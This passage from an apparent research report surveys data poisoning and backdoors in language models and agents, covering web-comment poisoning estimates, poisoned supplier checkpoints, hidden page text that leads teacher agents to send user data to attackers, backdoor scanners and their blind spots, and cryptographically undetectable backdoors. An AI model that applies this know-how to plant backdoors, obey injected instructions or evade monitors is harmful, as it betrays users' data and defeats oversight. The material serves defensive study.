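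For the first step, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text and ran the copies through the software that prepares Dolma 3. Extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept the comment in 71.9% of cases. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%. In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor, so getting that many into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

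| Step | Share that passes | Left from 190,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of these attempts would fail because the page has nowhere to post a comment. An attacker who visits only pages with comment sections needs to post about 6,300 comments, since around 4% of those survive. Choosing pages in English should reduce the number further. A program could easily post this many comments automatically.

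The estimate may still overstate what an attacker could do. Graf and colleagues counted pages that show comments, but some of those sites require an account or block spam. WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments, accepted anonymous posts under its default settings in a private test, but the researchers did not try this on real websites. They also tested only one developer's filters.

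A bigger problem is that 250 poisoned comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. Those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, mostly gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one car brand is better than another.

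Planted claims are therefore a more realistic goal for someone posting comments, but they had little effect in the same study. The smallest amount the researchers tried on their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments in the finished dataset. If 4% of comments survive, an attacker would have to post about 260,000. That amount shifted the model's preference by 2.3 percentage points, measured after instruction tuning. Comments can get into training data, but it is much less clear that they can change a finished assistant enough to be worth the effort.

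Advertisements failed as a way to get manipulated text into training data. An attacker can pay to place text on thousands of websites at once, but the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so the saved pages don't include the ads. Some crawlers do run the scripts, but the main content of the ads still did not appear in the extracted text.

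### Datasets and models from suppliers

A supplier can get manipulated data into a model more easily than someone who plants text on the web, because the supplier's data goes straight to the customer. The bank might download a set of example conversations to fine-tune its assistant, or start from a free model that someone else has fine-tuned. Anyone who finds a leaked key with write access to the publisher's account could tamper with either.

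*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes two ways to compromise coding agents, which write and run software. A poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) can lead the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how well such attacks work on agents that use tools or browse websites. The attacks aimed to make the agents send private information to the attacker's server. For the tool-using agent, the researchers added poisoned examples to about 4,000 recordings of successful shopping tasks. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. The poisoned agents completed as many tasks as clean ones, so a developer is unlikely to notice the attack from the agent's performance.

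They also tested what happens when a customer fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on the tool-using agent. It worked every time on the web agent, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original training data. Poisoned examples had made up half of the training data in one case and a quarter in the other, but a dishonest supplier could poison a model just as heavily. More clean data might help, since a backdoor added during fine-tuning had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

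Building a poisoned model takes few resources. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which plants backdoors in coding agents, started with about 2,400 correctly solved programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on another 100 to 200. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning needed only four GPUs.

An ordinary virus scan is unlikely to find a backdoor in a poisoned model because the model contains no malicious code, as Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

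A supplier can also plant a backdoor without any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could do this by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. Checking the training data would not reveal this backdoor, so a customer also has to know who has handled the model since training.

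### Web pages that corrupt an agent's training recordings

Developers often train a small agent to imitate a larger one. This gives an attacker who controls a single website or tool a way to poison the small agent without touching its dataset. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning:

1. The developer sends a large "teacher" agent to carry out tasks on websites and records what it sees and does.
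2. One page contains text that people can't see, telling the agent to send the user's details to an outside server.
3. The teacher sometimes obeys, and the recording shows this as one more step in the task.
4. The developer trains a small "student" agent on the recordings, and the student learns to do the same when it sees that text.

In the web experiment, other AI models checked the recordings and kept only those that seemed sensible. Poisoned recordings still got through and made up 1,242 of about 54,000 training examples. In the shopping experiment, the attacker controlled a tool that supposedly logged compliance information, and 200 of 4,000 examples were poisoned.

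Hidden instructions can also divert an agent that has never trained on them, so the researchers tried the same text on the student models before and after training:

| Test | Attack success before training | Attack success after training on the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping tasks with tools | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 41% | 91.65% |

Part of this increase may come from improved skill rather than the poison. Before training, the web agent completed fewer than 1% of its tasks, so it may sometimes have tried to obey the hidden text and failed. A student trained on clean recordings would have been a better comparison. Even so, the shopping result is hard to explain by skill alone, because that agent's task completion rate rose from 23% to 44% with training, much less than its attack success rate did.

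This route matters for any company that trains on records of its agents' work, because the next version of an agent can learn to reliably follow an instruction that fooled the previous version once.

### Known campaigns and incidents

Everything described so far in this section is a demonstration by researchers. There are very few documented cases of people deliberately poisoning training data outside research, and there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a hidden backdoor from poisoned data in a widely used commercial model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, owned by a reseller showing advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. In a talk about this research, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said there were about 6,000 papers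 on attacks against machine learning but almost no "real" attacks. Microsoft has not seen Lazarus used in a real attack either, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

Some people have openly tried to spoil training data as a protest. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes how, after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, artists uploaded images that said "NoAI" to the portfolio site ArtStation. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows the links collects a practically endless supply of code with deliberate errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the group says it wants to damage AI systems because it sees them as a threat to humanity, and that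 an anonymous source said its members work for major US AI companies.

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has affected a model. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the bad code. The project's goal is also difficult, because making a model worse overall requires poisoning a sizeable share of its training data.

Propaganda is the most substantial case of data manipulation. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, known as Pravda, that spread pro-Russian material in several European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. In response, TildeOpen's developers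 filtered the multilingual model's Russian-language data for propaganda.

The number of articles shows how much effort went into the campaign, but not whether it worked. Developers may have removed many of the articles as duplicates or low-quality text. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have found it through a web search while answering, which requires no change to its parameters. To show that training was responsible, a researcher would have to turn off web search and compare the model with one not trained on the articles.

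Governments also influence training data through state media, meaning news outlets they own, run or heavily influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched such outlets against a large collection of web text used for training. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. Among the state media pages in English, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) cites a *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues whose title says that state media control influences language models. This may well be the most important way an outside party already shapes deployed models. It isn't a covert attack, though, since these outlets publish openly and mostly write for people.

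The lack of reported backdoors is only weak evidence that there are none. Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage goes unreported, because victims don't want to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. Even when someone uses a backdoor's trigger, the result may look like an ordinary error. Outsiders can rarely check for themselves. For example, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion but described the data for a 2024 version only vaguely.

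Suppose that one backdoor in ten eventually became public. A single backdoor would then have a 90% chance of staying secret, so the absence of reports would be almost no evidence against it. If there were 20, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 12%. The absence of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread poisoning than against a few careful attacks. Attackers may also have had little reason to poison training data, since they can often manipulate a finished model more easily.

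### Manipulating a model after training

Attacks on a finished model work through the data it receives while in use. They leave its parameters unchanged, so they usually end when someone removes the manipulated data. Poisoning, which manipulates the training data, can persist in the model after the poisoned examples are removed and can affect everyone who uses it.

| Attack | What the attacker manipulates | What stops it |
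|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Retraining without them, or further training that removes the effect |
| Adversarial example | A single input | Rejecting that input |
| Retrieval poisoning | A document the system looks up | Deleting the document |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content an agent reads during a task | Removing the content, though the agent may already have acted on it |

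To make an **adversarial example**, the attacker searches for a small change δ to the input x. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this search as:

maximise L(F(x + δ; θ), y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

F is the model, y is the correct answer, and ε limits the size of the change so that people don't notice it. The attacker keeps the parameters θ fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss, which is the reverse of training. An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel. Without them, the attacker can send the model many queries or develop the change on a similar model. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compared, covering several kinds of attack, 36 assumed the attacker had no knowledge of the model's internals.

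Defences against adversarial examples are still incomplete. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their model classified about 74% correctly under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Ordinary models classify more than 99% correctly without an attack.

**Retrieval poisoning** targets systems that search a store of documents before answering, as the bank's assistant might do to look up the terms of a loan. A planted document has to rank highly in the search for a particular question and then cause the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues showed in 2024 that planting five texts per question could produce the wrong answer about 90% of the time, even in a store with millions of texts. The bank could undo the attack by deleting the five texts, whereas false information learned in pretraining could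 require new training to correct.

Some assistants also keep notes about a user between conversations. Microsoft uses the term memory poisoning for planting false facts or instructions in these notes, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences. Unlike training data poisoning, this doesn't change the model. Its effects can last as long, but they are limited to users whose notes the attacker has altered.

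Boisvert and colleagues measured success rates of 17% and 41% before training. These are results for **indirect prompt injection**, since the agents had not yet learned from the poisoned recordings. They come from two small open models and one piece of text for each, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial agents. An attacker using indirect prompt injection needs no access to the training data and doesn't have to wait months for a developer to train a new model.

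Attackers are already targeting the tools around these agents. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma got into dozens of Microsoft's repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reports that it used AI coding tools to reach its targets, instead of a malicious package that a developer would have to download. The attack worked through files in trusted repositories, but it did not poison a model.

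## How manipulated data and hidden backdoors are detected and contained

Poisoned data can reach a model through a web page, a supplier or an agent's own recordings, and no single check covers all of these routes. A defender can check the data before training, limit the influence of each example during training, and inspect the model afterwards. The checks that are most reliable and need the fewest resources come first, but they catch only one kind of attack.

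### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A published list of hashes protects a dataset against swapped files. If an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces a picture hosted there, the new file's hash won't match the list, so the download program discards it. To pass the check, the attacker would need a different picture with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make one for SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 256-bit codes, and trying pictures at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

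An attacker who can edit the list of hashes can replace the picture and its hash together. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who steals only the publisher's account password can upload an altered list but can't sign it.

Neither method protects against data that was already malicious when the publisher collected it. If someone gets a false edit into a Wikipedia snapshot, the publisher hashes the snapshot with the edit included, so every later copy passes the check.

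A provenance record helps with the clean-up by listing each step in a dataset's history, with hashes of the files before and after the step and the signature of whoever carried it out. The bank's record might show that the warehouse exported one file, a contractor added labels, and a script then removed 2,000 rows. The record doesn't prove that the contractor was honest, but if the contractor turns out to be dishonest, the bank can find the affected rows and every model trained on them. Signing the finished weights exposes any later edit, including one that changes only a few neurons.

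### Filtering suspicious examples

Outlier filters remove examples that differ from the rest of the data, and quality filters remove text that looks like junk. Both should work well against the random tokens in the 250-document experiment. They work less well against ordinary prose, such as the factual statements that Hu and colleagues found most effective as poison.

In the study by Graf and colleagues, a low share of the pages with planted comments passed the filters. This is weak evidence of how well filters detect poison, because many of the pages used in the study would have failed without the comment.

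A second model can also look for poison directly. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) uses a pretrained model, ImageBind, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate clean pictures from poisoned ones. In tests on 176,200 images and three attacks, a support vector machine did best of the four classifiers. The classifier learns from examples of known attacks, so the defender has to add a new detector for each new attack. General-purpose AI checkers are not a sure substitute, since those Boisvert and colleagues used let more than 1,200 poisoned examples through.

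Even a filter that misses some poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant more of them. If it catches a fraction d, an attacker who needs n poisoned documents in the training data has to plant n / (1 − d). An attacker who needs 250 would have to plant 2,500 at a detection rate of 90%, and 25,000 at 99%.

The filter will also discard clean data. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. If each document had 1,000 tokens, a false positive rate of 1% would remove 2.6 million clean documents. A developer of large models can probably do without them. At the same rate, a bank with 100,000 loan files would lose 1,000, which might include the files of most of its unusual customers.

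### Training many models and letting them vote

Partition aggregation limits the effect of poisoned examples without the defender having to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a version in which the defender divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and gives the answer with the most votes. A hash of each example determines its shard, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others and can affect only one model.

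Suppose the bank uses 1,000 shards. For one application, 700 models predict repayment, 200 predict default and 100 predict late repayment. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for repayment into a vote for default, which narrows the gap by two. The number of examples that cannot change the answer is:

(700 − 200) / 2 = 250

After 250 such changes, the vote would be tied at 450 each. If the bank's rule for ties favours default, the guarantee drops to 249 changes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different shard, so the guarantee covers only 125 alterations.

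According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not also fool models trained on clean data.

More shards allow a larger guarantee, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column shows how many training examples could be added or removed with the right answer still guaranteed for half of the test images.

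| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below half |

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures but use only the labels from its own shard. With 1,000 shards, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It might suit a bank that trusts its records but not the contractor who labels them.

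Partition aggregation is impractical for pretraining a large language model. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 1,000 models leaves 260 million for each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, while the full dataset would support one with 13 billion. All 1,000 models would also have to run for every answer. The guarantee could cover at most 500 poisoned documents, half the number of models, and someone who posts text automatically could plant more.

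Fine-tuning is more manageable. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose software tools, each on 100 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system choose a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning, but each answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

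Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one word affects all the words after it. Ghitu and Wicker used simple voting among 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers. They could guarantee that nine changed examples would not alter the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Simple backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier took 20 to 90 examples, more than this guarantee covers.

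Voting among models trained on separate shards of the data can still help when poisoned examples reach too many shards for the guarantee to hold. Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 shards. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the 20 models voting together. One possible reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data.

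### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't check its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. Microsoft published it in February 2026. It makes use of memorisation, which is normally a privacy problem, because poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

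1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. A poisoned model often writes out its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
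4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the questions p:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the words of the question attend little to the candidate. In poisoned models, the parts of a trigger mostly attend to each other, as if the model were processing the trigger separately from the question. L_ent is low when the output becomes less random, which happens when a trigger forces a particular reply. L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The Greek letters set the weight of each term.

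The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that insert security flaws into code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. On a site with hundreds of thousands of models, even a 1% false positive rate would produce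 thousands of false alarms.

The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step has to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed sentences and another, based on a code analysis tool, for security flaws. A backdoor with a different purpose might need its own test. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, can't examine models available only through an online service, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The experiments covered only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the scanner would find one planted by a few hundred documents during pretraining.

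### Triggers made of ordinary language

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from odd strings to natural phrases as backdoor triggers. These phrases fit into normal text and get past detectors based on GPT models. A trigger can also be a set of small pieces spread over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

Such triggers are harder to recover from a model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model. Only one related to the trigger, and it was a calm question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result casts doubt on whether its first step works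 for triggers of this kind. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied poisoned models that have no separate trigger and insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they do a certain task. One mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the verses it wrote. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on 141 tasks and picks the three where the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's. The audit needs only the models' answers and the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not the weights.

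Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the poisoned task in 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models, which had picked up the phrase "make sure" from its training. When the researchers left the poisoned task off the audit's list of tasks, it passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. A bank could use this method to check a supplier's fine-tuning, but it would have to guess which tasks an attacker might target. Poison from pretraining would probably go unnoticed, because the base model would contain it too.

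### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove them. Adversarial training (here, training the model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour) even made the backdoors harder to detect.

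Training on refusals weakens a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but often only slightly. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared several defenses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three kinds of trigger. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
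| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing the smallest fine-tuned parameters | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR did well against the random string but ruined the model, cutting its score for helpful answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

In the dummy backdoor method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same purpose as the attacker's, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This training also disables the attacker's unknown backdoor, apparently because the two backdoors change the model's internal activity in similar ways. The method used only 200 examples for each step and didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the tested model's answers.

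The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult users did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. Souly and colleagues' result also supports this, since they quickly removed their German backdoor by training against German answers.

Other methods try to work without knowing the trigger in advance. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input. In that work, the method improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown.

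### What the guarantees cover

Hashes and signatures guarantee that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, provided that the cryptography holds and nobody has stolen the key. Partition aggregation guarantees that a model's answer won't change if no more than a stated number of training examples are poisoned. Differential privacy gives a related guarantee, which the next section covers. The filters, scanners, audits and removal methods described here come with no guarantee, and the evidence that they work comes from tests on particular attacks.

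An attacker who knows how a defence works can design around it, so high detection rates on known attacks may not last. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could make a backdoor ignore inputs that only partly match its trigger. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build a backdoor whose internal activity doesn't resemble the dummy's, and they did not test their method against one.

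For some backdoors, no efficient detector can exist if standard assumptions in cryptography are true. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this using the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train its loan model. The company could use a digital signature scheme like this:

1. It trains an honest model and creates a private signing key.
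2. It adds a hidden check for whether the last digits in an application form a valid signature of the rest.
3. If they don't, the model gives its honest answer. If they do, it approves the loan.
4. The company sells applicants the right digits.

The bank could test millions of applications without hitting a valid signature by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the version without the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. They also showed that such a backdoor can survive further training.

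This first result covers any model, but only if the bank can't look inside, because someone who examined the program might notice the added check. A second result holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data. Here the company runs the correct training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It does not cover modern language models. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic circuits directly into a language model's weights, so that nobody without the key can trigger the backdoor.

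Both theorems assume that the attacker trains or modifies the model. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because earlier research found statistical traces of such data. An attacker who only publishes web pages is therefore in a much weaker position than a dishonest supplier.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that when attackers can act only through the labels of training examples, a defender can learn to recognise any trigger the model learns, by running the same training on the same number of labelled examples. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both reached about 90% accuracy on a simple secret rule, and neither did better than guessing on a rule designed to be hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and usually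 has none until someone has discovered the attack, so the proof helps more with investigating attacks than with discovering them.

### Containing a backdoor that nobody has found

Since no detector can find every backdoor, companies also need to limit the damage one could do. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input, which can disrupt a signal hidden in an application's last digits. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes. If the bank hires a company only for its computers, it can supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company ran the training correctly, although producing that proof takes much more computation than the training.

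Defenders can also monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They worked even when the researchers built them without examples of the trigger. The paper warns that they may fail on other kinds of models, or if the attacker trains the backdoor to evade them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off certain internal features suppressed a backdoor that made models change language. The features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so detecting a backdoor may not show which features to switch off.

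Restricting what a model can do can stop a backdoor from causing harm even if nobody knows the backdoor exists. Hu and colleagues poisoned agents so that they downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it. The download would fail if the agents could connect only to approved addresses. Such restrictions don't help when the harmful output looks like normal work, such as a loan approval or code with a subtle security flaw, so someone has to check the output itself.

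## How poisoning and privacy attacks reinforce each other

Poisoning can make a model leak more of its training data, and leaked data can help an attacker write better poison. Computer security has an old rule that privacy is impossible without integrity. For example, someone who can alter an encrypted message can sometimes work out its contents from how the recipient's software reacts to the altered versions. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed that the same rule applies to training data.

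Privacy attacks can also aid poisoning. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a dishonest coordinator in federated learning who reconstructs text from the participants' updates and uses it to write poisoned examples. Secure aggregation combined with noisy updates did not prevent this when the noise was low enough for the model to keep learning.

### Turning an ordinary record into an outlier

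Membership inference works best on unusual records, because they change the model most. An attacker can make an ordinary record unusual by poisoning the data around it.

The effect is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour model that gives each new case the majority label of the three most similar stored records. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the bank's data includes a certain applicant, who repaid. The attacker contributes two copies of the applicant's record, one marked "repaid" and one marked "defaulted", plus a slightly altered copy marked "defaulted", then queries the model with the applicant's record. If the real record is in the data, two of the three exact matches are marked "repaid", so the model returns "repaid". If it isn't, the altered copy is the third most similar record, and the model returns "defaulted". As long as no other record is as similar to the applicant's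 as the altered copy, this single query reveals whether the applicant is in the data.

A single record rarely decides a neural network's answer, but a similar attack still works. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs and added copies of a target picture, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, so the correctly labelled original has an unusually large effect if it is also in the data. Without the copies, the model's confidence in the right label for one picture of a ship was at least 99.98%, whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if it had also trained on the correctly labelled original, and at most 2.4% if it hadn't.

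With eight copies per target (about 0.03% of the training data), the LiRA attack caught 59% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, up from 7%. If 1% of the candidates were members, the share of flagged pictures that were members would rise from 41% to 86%. The copies affected the previously safest pictures most. Four copies raised the share of these caught from 0.1% to 43%. An audit that finds an ordinary customer's record safe is therefore weak evidence that the record would stay safe if an attacker targeted that customer.

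Poisoning also helps attackers extract training data. Tramèr and colleagues hid six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. With 64 poisoned passages, the median number of guesses needed to find a number fell from 9,018 to 230 when the attacker also chose the text just before it. Without control over that text, poisoning cut the guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger effects on records with a fixed format, such as a name followed by a social security number. The attacker knows the format but not the number. With 100 poisoned examples per secret, models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters gave 54% to 100% of the secrets a probability above one half, compared with at most 1% before poisoning. The models were trained for 20 passes over the data, which probably exaggerates the risk for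 a company that trains for two or three. In a federated version, one malicious participant out of ten achieved the same result for 83% to 100% of the secrets, all held by other participants.

### One contributor among many

Companies often fine-tune models on conversations that users submit or that a chatbot service records. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one dishonest contributor could expose what the others had written. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 mathematics and coding examples, plus 50 to 200 poisoned ones. The attacker knew the general subject but not the base model or anyone else's examples, and saw only the fine-tuned model's text output.

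The poisoned examples taught the model to respond to the name of a topic with a question about it. The attacker then asked about many topics and collected tens of thousands of answers. In the strongest case, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of other people's questions that the model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% (about 120 questions) to 8.84% (445 questions). With 100 poisoned examples, the share rose for every combination of model and dataset, though the increase ranged from 8% to more than fourfold. The attack was usually weaker when the attacker could only chat with a hosted model and had no control over its replies.

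Some of the matches may be lucky guesses. The base model matched only 0.04% of the questions in the strongest case, but it had not learned the dataset's style, so similar questions left out of training would be a better control.

Furukawa and Oprea also tried to filter out 100 poisoned examples, using three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Five of the ten set-ups found none of them. The best overall found 39%, and nearly two-thirds of what it flagged was clean. These results may understate how well filtering works in general, because the researchers removed repeated text before running the detectors, which hid the similar wording of the poisoned requests. An attacker could vary the wording, though.

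Training the model only on the answers, and not on the users' questions, reduced the leakage, but poisoning still increased leakage in most cases.

### Base models that trap data

A supplier can also build the leak into a base model before the customer fine-tunes it. Feng and Tramèr did this in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) by changing the weights so that certain units each respond to very few records. As described earlier, dividing a unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers a record if no other record affected that unit. Fine-tuning adds a multiple of the gradient to the weights, so an attacker who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can take the difference and do the same division. Later records would normally overwrite the captured one, but these units switch off after the first capture.

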